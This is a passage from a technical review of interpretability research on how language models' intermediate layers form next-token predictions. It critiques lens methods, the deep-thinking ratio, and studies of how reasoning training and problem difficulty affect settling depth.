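However, a lens whose output didn't depend on the text could also pass this test. Suppose it gave the final layer's average distribution at every position, with "the" at 5% and every other token lower. Each token's average probability would match the final layer's exactly, yet "the" would be the top guess every time. Matching averages therefore don't show that the early guesses come from the vector.

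In the other test, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers. This is better evidence, because the loss gave the lens almost no direct push toward that word. But the direction that Liu and colleagues found could also explain the result. If the lens's constant vector b_l points along that direction, the scores of all common tokens rise together. The other common tokens still counted in the loss, so training could have moved b_l in that direction to raise their scores, which would have raised the score of "the" too.

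A bias from the lens would be strongest in the early layers, which is where Gupta and colleagues found the preference. This is because a fitted predictor relies on averages where its input is uninformative and stops doing so as the input improves. Their further argument, that a bias in the lens would appear at every layer because they train every layer's map with the same loss, therefore does not hold.

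Removing b_l would be a more direct test. In Claude's early layers, this made the tuned lens almost match the logit lens. If Pythia behaves the same way, removing b_l would replace the common tokens in the tuned lens's output with the rare ones that the logit lens shows.

Even at the first layer, the tuned lens's top guess for Pythia varies with the text, and up to a quarter of its guesses fall outside the ten most common tokens. The vector at that layer still mostly encodes the current token, which is enough to predict, for example, that "the" often follows "of". So the results show that an affine map can extract little beyond common tokens from an early layer, but they are much weaker evidence that the layer itself promotes those tokens.

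The same problem affects one of the paper's results about timing. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. But if the lens puts "the" on top by default, "the" will seem to arrive early whenever it is the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they recorded the last time a token crossed each rank threshold, but that doesn't solve the problem, since a default guess that turns out to be right never has to change.

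Their results on facts are harder to explain this way. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Most parts of names are not among the most common tokens, so a default guess at common tokens can't explain the order. More probably, "City" is easier to predict once "New York" has appeared. In ordinary text, then, some middle layers do hold a readable guess that depends on the context, and it appears earlier when the token is more predictable.

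### A layer where the answer settles

On multiple-choice questions, the prediction can change suddenly. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, published in July 2026, Aravindan and Kejriwal asked four models to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The next token was therefore also the final answer, which is seldom true in a reasoning trace. They used the logit lens at every layer to rank the four letters against one another. They define the hard decision layer as the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves most.

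The table gives their results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy from it onwards | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

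Each model's decision layer was nearly the same across four sets of questions. For Qwen and Llama, the layer also stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of options. Fine-tuning these two models moved it in only one case, from layer 23 to layer 18 for Llama on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

"Hard decision" describes Qwen well. On QASC, a set of science questions, the eventual choice had an average rank of 2.31 just before layer 25 and 1.04 at layer 25, where 1 means always on top. The term fits Llama less well. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, Llama's eventual choice had an average rank of 1.97 at the decision layer, which is closer to the 2.5 expected by chance than to 1. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA also kept rising after the decision layer. The definition picks out the largest change, which exists even when the prediction shifts gradually.

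The near-chance accuracy before the decision layer could also mean either that the model hasn't chosen yet or that it has chosen in a form the logit lens can't read as a letter. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge part of this problem, noting that earlier layers might represent an option as "b" or "second", while their analysis counts only the capital letter. The labels also affect how sharp the change looks. With Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy on QASC averaged 57% from the decision layer onwards and reached 77% only at the end. With letters, it averaged 70% and ended at 72%.

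Gupta and colleagues ran a related experiment that does not depend on a lens. They took the vector at the answer position of a sentiment question, where the options were "positive" and "negative", and patched it into the same layer while the model answered a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. Later layers can evidently recover the set of options from the rest of the prompt after an early patch. In three of the models, but not in Llama3-8B, the answers switched at the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the options at the top. This supports a real change partway through the network, although the change concerns which options are available, not which one the model picks.

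There is less evidence for open-ended text. Aravindan and Kejriwal examined Qwen's 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th output tokens on maths word problems. The top token stabilised at around layer 25 for each, but the change was less pronounced, and lower-ranked tokens showed no clear pattern. They call this result preliminary, and they already knew which layer to look at.

### Three bands in Claude

The J-lens gives different results. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the J-lens's top tokens included Claude Sonnet 4.5's top prediction for the next token. The rate was near zero in the early layers, began to rise at about 38% of the model's depth, climbed slowly until about 92%, and rose sharply in the last few layers.

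Other measures showed similar boundaries. In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens's scores looked close to random noise. In the middle band, the readout peaked sharply on a few tokens, and the top token tended to stay the same from one position to the next. Near the output, it changed more often again. A guess at the next token should change with almost every word, so a readout that stays the same across several words is probably not a guess at the next token.

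Some of this persistence comes from the lens itself. Ostrow and colleagues showed that its averaging favours lasting content over content that changes from token to token, and much of what makes one next word more likely than another changes that quickly. A low match with the next token in the middle band therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack a next-token guess.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lower boundary without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the input vector for the country name with a mixture of two countries' vectors in varying proportions. In the early layers, the vector at that position shifted gradually as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So the model's processing does change at that depth, and the boundary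 is not just an artefact of the J-lens. The boundary may be less sharp than it looks in the charts, because the researchers sampled only 25 layers and saw a more gradual transition in some models.

### Copying "crookedly" while working out 3² − 2

One example from Gurnee and colleagues shows the difference between the middle readout and the next token especially clearly. They told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2. The model writes "crookedly" as several tokens, and they read the J-lens at "ook". The next token should be "edly", which the model can predict just by copying the sentence from the prompt.

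Going up through the layers at this one position, the J-lens showed:

1. "arithmetic" and "math", which describe the side task;
2. "nine", which is 3²;
3. "seven", which is 9 − 2, with "answer" and "equals" nearby;
4. "edly", in the last few layers.

"Nine" belongs to a different task from the copying, and later layers do not refine it into "edly" the way they refined "autoreceptor" into "autoregressive". When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, the same position gave "fruit" and "thinking", then "orange", and again "edly" at the end. The copied text and the next token were the same in both cases, so the instruction caused the difference in the middle layers.

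They repeated this with many sums and categories. The side task's answer almost never reached the top of the J-lens readout when the prompt didn't mention the task, but it did in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it. Mentioning the sum or category without any instruction worked nearly as well, so the readout is weaker evidence of deliberate concentration than the "crookedly" example alone suggests.

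On a mental-arithmetic prompt, the logit lens, like the J-lens, gave "nine" and then "seven", and missed only the earlier "arithmetic" and "math". The contrast with GPT-2 therefore does not come only from the choice of lens. A logit lens readout can be an early guess at the next token in one text and an intermediate value from a separate calculation in another.

### Where "provisional next-token belief" fits

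These results are compatible because a single vector can support several readouts. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt part of Sonnet 4.5's vectors from a few J-lens directions. At each layer, that part accounted for at most 10% of the variation, which leaves plenty of room for information about the next token. They also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers, sparing any token that was already among the model's ten most likely outputs. In ordinary text, most of the model's next-token predictions survived. Much of next-token prediction thus seems to rely on information that the J-lens does not display.

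The results depend on the lens, even within one model. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens ranked the eventual top token in the thousands, far below where the logit lens put it. The results also vary by model, and the studies measured different things. Aravindan and Kejriwal ranked four letters against one another, which is a much easier test than finding the right token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A model has little need to hold the result of a sum in its middle layers when processing a Wikipedia passage, whereas the crookedly prompt was designed to create that need.

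"Provisional next-token belief" fairly describes the last few layers, where all three lenses converge on the token the model is about to predict, although the prediction is mostly settled by then.

It is only partly accurate to say that the middle layers hold a guess at the next token. They often contain enough information to predict it, and on multiple-choice questions the leading answer can settle between 56% and 80% of the way through the layers. But the same layers can also hold a topic, a side task or an intermediate value, and a lens may rank any of these first. If a lens shows "seven" at a middle layer, that could be a guess at the next word or the answer to a sum, and the readout alone doesn't show which.

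The phrase "a guess at the next token" fits worst in roughly the first third of the network. GPT-2 gives some sensible guesses there, but so would a lens that always favoured common words. To show that an early readout is a guess about a particular text, researchers would need to compare it with the same lens's readouts of vectors from unrelated texts. If it matches the model's actual next token no better than those readouts do, the guess comes from the lens or from general word frequencies rather than from anything specific to the text.

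## Which tokens in a reasoning trace settle early, and which settle late?

In one answer from gpt-oss-120b, Chen and colleagues found that words that follow from grammar or a stock phrase tended to settle early, while the results of calculations settled late. For each token, they measured how far the logit lens's distribution at each of the 36 layers was from the final one. The model was answering a question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on its "high" reasoning setting.

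Predictions for function words such as "and" and "is" often come close to their final form in fairly shallow layers. So do predictions for "boxed", which is part of the template for presenting an answer, and for the end-of-text marker. Tokens that complete an expression after "+" or "=" settle only in deeper layers, as do the answers "13" and "(D)". After the model has written "13" once, that token gradually appears in earlier layers.

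### What one chart can support

The chart shows at which layer the next token becomes readable. It doesn't establish that early layers handle local symbols and deeper layers do the algebra. Its colours measure distance from the final prediction, so a layer that gives nonsense can have the same colour as one that gives an intermediate value. The chart therefore doesn't show what the layers hold before "13" settles, or whether any of them is calculating.

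The late tokens are also symbols. "13" settles late at first and earlier afterwards, so the kind of symbol can't determine the layer at which it settles. The model probably has to work out the first "13" but can copy the later ones from its own text. Copied tokens don't always settle early, though. In the GPT-2 example from the previous section, the lens showed the repeated word "plasma" only in the very last layers.

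Function words may only appear to settle early, so this result needs a control for bias toward common tokens. In GPT-2 small, a fixed bias of this kind produced much of the apparent early guess. If a lens on gpt-oss-120b had a similar bias, a default guess of "and" that happened to be right would look like early settling. Chen and colleagues present the chart as a motivating example, and one passage is not enough to tell how often the pattern holds.

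*Test-time Prompt Intervention* (Yang, Si et al., 2025), published six months earlier, includes two similar charts. The early layers' distributions differ little from the final layer's in a passage where the model repeats itself or affirms what it has just written, but they differ a lot in a passage of mathematical reasoning. This fits the explanation that copied text is easier to predict, but these two passages were also hand-picked.

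Yang and colleagues use the difference to choose between reasoning steps. Their system generates several candidates for the next step and, for each one, averages the distance between a few early layers and the last layer across its tokens. It favours candidates with a large distance, as long as the model also gives them a high probability. Without the distance score, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 75.8% to 74.4%, with responses of about the same length. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on GPQA but rose by 0.3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The score therefore seems to carry some useful information, but it doesn't show where a token settles, because a token that settles halfway up the network can have the same score as one that settles at the top.

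### From colours to a ratio

The distance in these charts is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It measures how much more spread out the average of two distributions is than the distributions themselves:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

H is the entropy, the sum of −p log p over all tokens. We can compute the divergence for the "2x =" example, where the early layer gave "2" 81% and the last layer gave "4" 87%. The average of the two distributions gives "2" 46%, "4" 52% and "x" 2%, and has an entropy of 1.096 bits. The original distributions have entropies of 0.786 and 0.636 bits, with a mean of 0.711. The divergence is the difference between 1.096 and 0.711, which is 0.385 bits, or 0.27 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

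*Beyond Entropy* (2026) notes that JSD doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions and cannot exceed log 2, which is 1 bit or about 0.69 nats. Chen and colleagues don't specify the base of their logarithm, but they get meaningful results with a threshold of 0.75. They must be using bits, because in nats every layer would fall below that threshold.

They define the settling depth c and the deep-thinking ratio (DTR) as follows, where D_l is the JSD between layer l and the last layer, L:

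c = the first layer l at which min(D_1, …, D_l) ≤ 0.5

DTR = the share of tokens with c ≥ 0.85 × L

For gpt-oss-120b, a token counts as deep-thinking if it settles in layers 31 to 36. A token that settles at layer 30 doesn't count, even though layer 30 isn't early. In a lay summary for the ICML machine-learning conference, Chen and colleagues write that the model settles easy words "on the ground floor". DTR can't show that these words settle so early, because it treats a token that settles at layer 2 the same as one that settles at layer 30.

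The paper's pseudocode has a different cutoff, 0.15 × L, and its discussion of the cutoff isn't consistent either. The formula above is probably the correct one. Two example responses in the paper have DTRs of 13.9% and 19.0%. With the pseudocode's cutoff, more than four fifths of their tokens would have to settle in the first five layers.

### What counts as settled?

Chen and colleagues take the minimum over all layers so far to make the definition strict, but this doesn't change where a token settles, because the running minimum first falls to 0.5 or below at the same layer as the divergence itself. If the divergences in a five-layer model are 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the token settles at layer 2 by this definition, even though the divergence rises back above 0.5 for the next two layers. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) instead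 requires the divergence to stay below the threshold at every later layer, so the same token settles at layer 5.

The threshold is also looser than it may sound, since the "2x =" example meets it while "2" is still the most probable token. If the last layer gives one token a probability of 100%, the JSD drops to 0.5 once a middle layer gives that token about 29%, even if a single other token has the remaining 71%. "Settled" here means that the eventual token has become a serious candidate, though another token may still be more probable.

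The printed formula leaves out the final normalisation. If the computation does too, settling depth could also change. In the "2x =" example, doubling the early vector to (4, 1) raises its divergence from the final distribution to 0.60 bits, up from 0.385, so the token would no longer count as settled at that layer. The formula from Yang and colleagues also omits the normalisation, while Yauw and colleagues write it out.

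### Do better answers have a higher ratio?

Chen and colleagues interpret late settling as a sign that the model is putting more effort into a token, so they tested whether responses with a higher DTR are more often correct. Their eight model variants were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each at low, medium and high reasoning settings, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond.

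They sampled 25 responses to each question, grouped the responses into five bins by DTR, and correlated the bins' DTR with their average accuracy. This gave one correlation for each of the 32 combinations of model variant and benchmark.

DTR's correlations with accuracy average 0.683, or 0.687 according to the paper's text. The average for response length is −0.594, so longer responses were usually less accurate. DTR's correlation was negative in only two of the 32 cases, both on AIME 2024 (−0.192 for gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking).

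DTR has a smaller lead over measures of confidence. Self-certainty measures how far the last layer's distribution is from uniform. Its correlation with accuracy averaged 0.605 and was negative in three cases. DTR's correlation was higher in 21 of the 32 cases: eight on AIME 2025, four on AIME 2024, three on GPQA-Diamond and six on HMMT 2025. Since self-certainty needs only the last layer, it may be possible to get much of DTR's predictive power without intermediate predictions.

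The binning makes these correlations look more precise than they are. Each is computed from five points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and 12 of the 32 do. The fact that 30 of the 32 correlations are positive is better evidence of a real relationship, although the cases are not independent because they share questions and model weights.

Averaging within bins also hides how much individual responses vary. Suppose accuracy rises in equal steps from 60% in the lowest bin to 64% in the highest, and the bins' DTRs are evenly spaced. The correlation would be 1, but DTR would be nearly useless for telling a right response from a wrong one. If the bins mix responses to different questions, the correlation could be high because easy questions produce responses with a high DTR, even if DTR doesn't pick out the better responses to a given question.

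### A ratio falls when a trace gets longer

The paper's two example responses answer the same AIME 2025 geometry problem. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a DTR of 13.9%, and the right one has 3,725 tokens and a DTR of 19.0%. The wrong response therefore has about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, and the right one has about 710. If each of these tokens reflects extra effort, the model put over five times as much extra effort into the wrong response. DTR measures the share of tokens that are deep-thinking, so a long, repetitive trace would have a low DTR if repeated text settles early.

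But length doesn't explain the whole correlation. Longer responses were more accurate in three of the 32 cases, all with gpt-oss-120b at its low setting, and DTR still correlated positively with accuracy in all three (0.930, 0.976 and 0.305). Comparing responses of similar length would separate the two effects better.

Chen and colleagues also found that raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting lowered its DTR but improved its accuracy. They suggest that at higher settings, the model spreads its computation over more tokens, each of which needs less revision. They warn that DTR may not be comparable across models or settings. At most, then, DTR helps compare the quality of reasoning in responses from the same model at the same setting.

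### The correlation depends on the distance

Chen and colleagues varied the threshold for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA and found a clear relationship with accuracy at 0.5 and 0.75, but a flatter one at 0.25. By the same calculation as before, if the last layer is certain of a token, a middle layer has to give that token only about 10% probability to meet a threshold of 0.75, but 58% to meet a threshold of 0.25.

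They also tried other distances on gpt-oss-120b at its medium setting:

| Distance | Correlation on AIME 2025 | Correlation on HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance between hidden vectors | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

They attribute the KL result to that measure's asymmetry and numerical instability. But they kept the threshold at 0.5, which is a much stricter requirement for KL. If the last layer is certain of a token, a middle layer has to give that token a probability of at least 61% (with KL in nats) or 71% (in bits) for it to count as settled. DTR may track accuracy because it records when the eventual token first becomes a serious candidate, rather than when the prediction stops changing. That would explain both this result and the threshold test, but the two tests used different models and benchmarks, so it is only a guess. If it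 is right, "settling" is a poor name for the part of the measure that tracks accuracy.

### Choosing responses after 50 tokens

Chen and colleagues also used DTR to save computation, in a method called Think@n. The model writes the first 50 tokens of 48 responses to a problem. The method calculates the DTR of each opening, continues only the half with the highest values, and takes a majority vote among their answers. The table compares this with a vote among all 48 complete responses.

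| | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (medium), all 48 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b (medium), Think@n | 94.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, all 48 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Think@n | 90.0% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 69.7% |

Think@n matched or beat the full vote's accuracy in every test and used 48% to 50% fewer tokens. On AIME 2025, for example, gpt-oss-120b used about 155,000 tokens per problem instead of 308,000. Think@n's accuracy lead there is either 2.0 or 4.7 points, because the paper gives the full vote's accuracy as 92.7% in one table and 90.0% in another, with the same token count. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

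Nearly all of the saving comes from abandoning half of the responses, which any selection rule would achieve. A vote among 24 randomly chosen responses would use about as much compute, so comparing it with Think@n would isolate what DTR contributes. The closest comparison in the paper chooses the half by self-certainty, which did worse than Think@n in seven of the eight cases and better in one, gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, where it scored 76.0%. Think@n selects among responses to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't explain its advantage. That makes the advantage better evidence for DTR than the binned correlations are.

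Why 50 tokens are enough is harder to explain. On AIME 2025, the first 50 tokens gave an accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 92.0% to 92.7% for openings of 100 to 2,000 tokens and 94.0% for complete responses. In both responses to the geometry problem, the opening mostly restates the circles and points from the question, so the model has done little difficult algebra by then. In an opening this short, a single token also changes the DTR by two percentage points. DTR may reflect something about how a response begins, such as a more direct style, that predicts success without measuring effort on the hard steps.

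### Late settling may be the normal case

By some definitions, most tokens are "deep-thinking" tokens, although the label suggests they are unusual. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, counts a token as settled once the logit lens's top token matches the last layer's and stays the same in every later layer. In gpt-oss-20b, the median token settled 0.87 of the way through the network, at the 21st of 24 layers, which is the first layer that Chen and colleagues count as deep. About 85% of the tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers.

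Across Hu's six models, the share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of layers ranged from 33% for Llama-3.1-8B to 85% for gpt-oss-20b, and it was above half in five of them. In most of the models, a small group of tokens settled early, separate from a large group that settled near the top. A later section discusses whether reasoning training explains the differences between models.

These figures are a weak guide to real reasoning traces. Hu used nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films, entered as raw text without the chat format that most of these models expect. Hu also always took the most probable token, which often made the output repetitive. On one prompt, 90% of gpt-oss-20b's tokens repeated earlier ones, compared with 44% to 82% with random sampling.

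Under Hu's definition, an easy choice can also settle late. The lens's distribution narrowed in the middle of the network, before the top token settled. If a comma and a full stop are about equally likely, a small change near the output can swap them. The token then counts as settling late, although both tokens have been candidates for many layers and the model may have done no difficult reasoning to choose between them.

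### Are the late tokens the important ones?

Yauw and colleagues tested this on three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs: two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion. They gave each model 200 problems in each of four areas: school mathematics, programming, logic and everyday knowledge. They kept the cutoffs of 0.5 and 85% but required the prediction to stay close to the final one.

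By this standard, between 46% and 76% of all tokens settled late, far above the 13.9% and 19.0% in the examples from Chen and colleagues. The stricter definition probably accounts for some of the gap, since it can only raise the share, but the models and problems also differ.

To find answer-relevant tokens, Yauw and colleagues estimated how much information each token's final-layer vector shares with a vector for the correct answer. They selected the tokens with unusually high values, which made up 1% to 3% of all tokens. On average, 82% of the selected tokens also settled late, with a range of 63% to 94% across models and areas. They call this "decisive evidence" that answer-relevant tokens are a subset of the late ones.

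This is too strong, because if 46% to 76% of all tokens settle late, tokens picked at random would settle late about that often. An average of 82% suggests that peaks are somewhat more likely than other tokens to settle late, but the lowest figure, 63% for Llama on programming, could be no better than chance. Which tokens count as peaks also depends on a smoothing setting. The 7-billion-parameter model's peaks were mainly punctuation and spaces with little smoothing, but mainly words such as "So" and "Let" with more.

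The most common late-settling tokens were spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the". This seems to contradict the chart from gpt-oss-120b, where function words settled early and answers settled late. The peaks were mostly words that organise the reasoning, such as "So", "Wait", "First" and "Total".

Both observations could still be correct. When more than half of all tokens settle late, a list of the most common late tokens will largely be a list of the most common tokens. Commas could top the list even if most commas settled early. To find out whether calculations settle later than function words, researchers would need the rate for each kind of token, such as the share of all commas that settle late and the share of all numbers after "=" that do. They would also need to separate numbers the model writes for the first time from numbers it can copy, since "13" settled at different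 depths within a single answer.

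## Do reasoning training and harder problems make predictions settle later?

Reasoning training and harder problems sometimes make predictions settle later, but the effect is small and depends on the measure. Predictions should settle later on difficult problems if a model spends more of its layers on harder steps, and reasoning training might delay them further. Two studies from 2025 found little sign of either effect. Later work found some evidence of later settling in more tightly controlled puzzles and in models trained with reinforcement learning.

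### Measuring how much depth a model uses

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mostly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten GSM8K problems. They first compared the length of what each layer adds with the length of the vector it adds to:

‖u_l‖ / ‖h_(l−1)‖

This ratio holds fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. For most of the first half, layers tend to add vectors that point against the running total, which erases some of its content. After the middle, the added vectors point the same way as the total and strengthen what is already there.

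A small addition can still matter, so the researchers also skipped layers. They ran the model normally, ran it again with one layer adding nothing, and recorded how much the later layers' additions changed. Those additions changed much less when the skipped layer was in the second half of the network than when it was in the first. Skipping a second-half layer also barely affected later tokens, but it affected the current token's prediction just as much as skipping a first-half layer. Consistent with this, the logit lens distribution starts to approach the final one at around the same layer. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network builds up information and the second half refines the current prediction. A model's effective depth is the number of layers before this shift from building up information to refining the prediction.

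To test whether harder problems use more depth, they calculated a depth score:

d = (1·e_1 + 2·e_2 + … + L·e_L) / (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_L)

Here e_l is the effect that skipping layer l has on later tokens. In a four-layer model, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 20/10 = 2, while effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 30/10 = 3. In tests with 20 examples at each level of difficulty, the score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question.

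This score can miss extra computation on a hard token because it measures only effects on later tokens. For example, when the prediction of "13" after an equals sign settles late, the late layers may be computing only that token.

Another of their experiments partly fills this gap. They replaced one token's vector with an uninformative average at a chosen layer, to find how deep in the network that token still affected the answer. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens stopped mattering at about the middle of the network. If the model had solved the problem in steps, the numbers for the later steps should have mattered until deeper layers. But attention could have brought all the numbers to the last position by then, leaving later layers to combine them there.

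### Reasoning training in Qwen-2.5

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used these methods to define three markers of effective depth. The first is the layer where additions switch from erasing to strengthening. The second is the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final distribution falls below half its maximum. The third is the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%. (Yi Hu is not the Hu who wrote *Dancing Tokens*.)

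They compared Qwen-2.5 base models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the markers on GSM8K before and after this training. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Size | Layers | Additions switch | Divergence halves | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 → 16 | 22 → 1 | 23 → 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 11 → 16 | 23 → 24 | 24 → 25 |
| 14B | 48 | 30 → 30 | 40 → 39 | 45 → 44 |
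| 32B | 64 | 46 → 42 | 57 → 55 | 59 → 58 |

Larger models have more effective layers, but these make up roughly the same share of the network. In the base models in the table, the divergence halves at a depth of 82% to 91%, depending on the model. The depth at which the additions switch varies more, from 43% to 73%.

Hu and colleagues also tested HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to an everyday description, and AIME 2024. Across the three tasks, four model sizes and three markers, the marker came later after reasoning training in 10 cases, earlier in 14 and at the same layer in 12. Most shifts were one or two layers. All ten later markers belong to the 1.5B and 7B models, whose base versions already specialised in mathematics, so either the size or the starting model could explain the pattern. In these tests, predictions did not generally settle later after reasoning training.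 Hu and colleagues suggest that these models reason better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

The jump from layer 22 to layer 1 is probably a fault in the marker, since the marker fell at layers 20 and 24 for the same model on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens markers are somewhat unstable.

Their results on difficulty are also mixed. From HellaSwag to AIME, the switch in the 32B base model's additions moved from layer 43 to layer 46, but both lens markers moved one layer earlier. These averages can easily hide a real effect, because much of a solution to an AIME problem is ordinary connecting text, and a few calculations that settle late would hardly change the average. The deep-thinking ratio is better suited to finding such cases because it counts late tokens individually.

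### Signs that training does delay settling

DeepSeek trained those Qwen models to imitate another model's traces. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) reports a different effect from reinforcement learning, using the logit lens to measure entropy across layers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 12 equally likely tokens, by layer 10 of 28. In a version trained with reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats, or about 148 tokens, until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern.

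Meng and colleagues interpret this as the base model settling on its predictions early. But entropy measures only how spread out a distribution is, and a lens can assign high probability to a token that later layers discard. Their wider comparison, over twelve pairs of models and benchmarks, also includes only problems that the trained model solved and the base model did not, which could exaggerate the difference.

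They also compared responses from a single base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to a set of competition problems. For each token, they recorded the first sampled layer with entropy of at most 0.25 nats. In the group of responses with the earliest average, 17% were correct, compared with 41% in the group with the latest. The measure is weak for individual responses, since a correct response had a later average than an incorrect one about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

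Of the six models Hu tested in *Dancing Tokens*, Llama-3.1-8B, the only base model, had the fewest late-settling tokens. In one run of 2,048 tokens, however, it fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces used 311. Predictions may settle early in looping text because it is easy to predict. Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since gpt-oss-20b also repeated itself heavily but had the most late-settling tokens. One base model is not enough to separate the effect of training from the effect of the loop.

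### Family stories with two to ten steps

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty more carefully. They gave models short family stories that required combining a set number of relationships, or hops. In one two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the text stops just before the word for Elizabeth's relationship to Michael, which should be "daughter". They generated 100 stories for each number of hops from two to ten. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to produce it without writing out any reasoning, and the hard step was not averaged with easier words.

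The tests covered pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens at the same layer regardless of the number of hops. In Phi-4-reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the answers to shorter stories began to appear several layers earlier than the answers to longer ones.

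Some larger models seem to need more layers to reach a plausible answer when the chain is longer. The total probability of all fourteen family words started to rise later on long stories, and this total doesn't depend on choosing the right word. Average accuracy also rose later, but that could be because models make more mistakes on long stories.

On ten-hop stories, Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy under the lens reached 50% in the middle layers but fell to 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a row of underscores. Curth and colleagues did not use the model's usual chat template, and they suspect that this led it to follow a format from its training.

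They then used patching to trace the information, changing one relationship in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and restoring the original vector at one layer and position. In longer stories, restoring the changed word's own vector stopped working at a lower layer, because the information had already spread to later tokens. The information also tended to reach the last position earlier in longer stories when they contained only brothers and sisters, but not when they were more varied. Longer chains therefore use more layers partly because the work starts earlier, which a measure of settling depth would not detect.

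Fine-tuning had a clearer effect. When Curth and colleagues updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on these stories, the answers to harder stories appeared later, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models trained by adjusting only the attention steps handled longer stories well, and the larger ones kept most of their language ability. After this lighter training, the lens showed the answers at similar depths for every number of hops, although patching showed that the models still used more layers to combine information for harder stories.

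In arithmetic, Csordás and colleagues found that small models they trained from scratch used more layers for later steps, whereas fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B mostly changed the last one or two tokens before the answer.

Curth and colleagues think Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. One of the checks by Curth and colleagues supports this. When they measured the size and direction of each layer's additions on the family stories, the differences between hop counts were small and inconsistent across model families. The size of the effect found on the same stories can therefore depend on the measure.

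A model may also not normally use its layers in the most effective way. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a method that builds a separate schedule of a trained model's layers for each input. Harder inputs needed longer schedules. This suggests that extra layers can help with difficult problems, but not that an unmodified model, which runs every layer once, reserves its later layers for them.

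### Entropy by layer in Qwen3 and Llama

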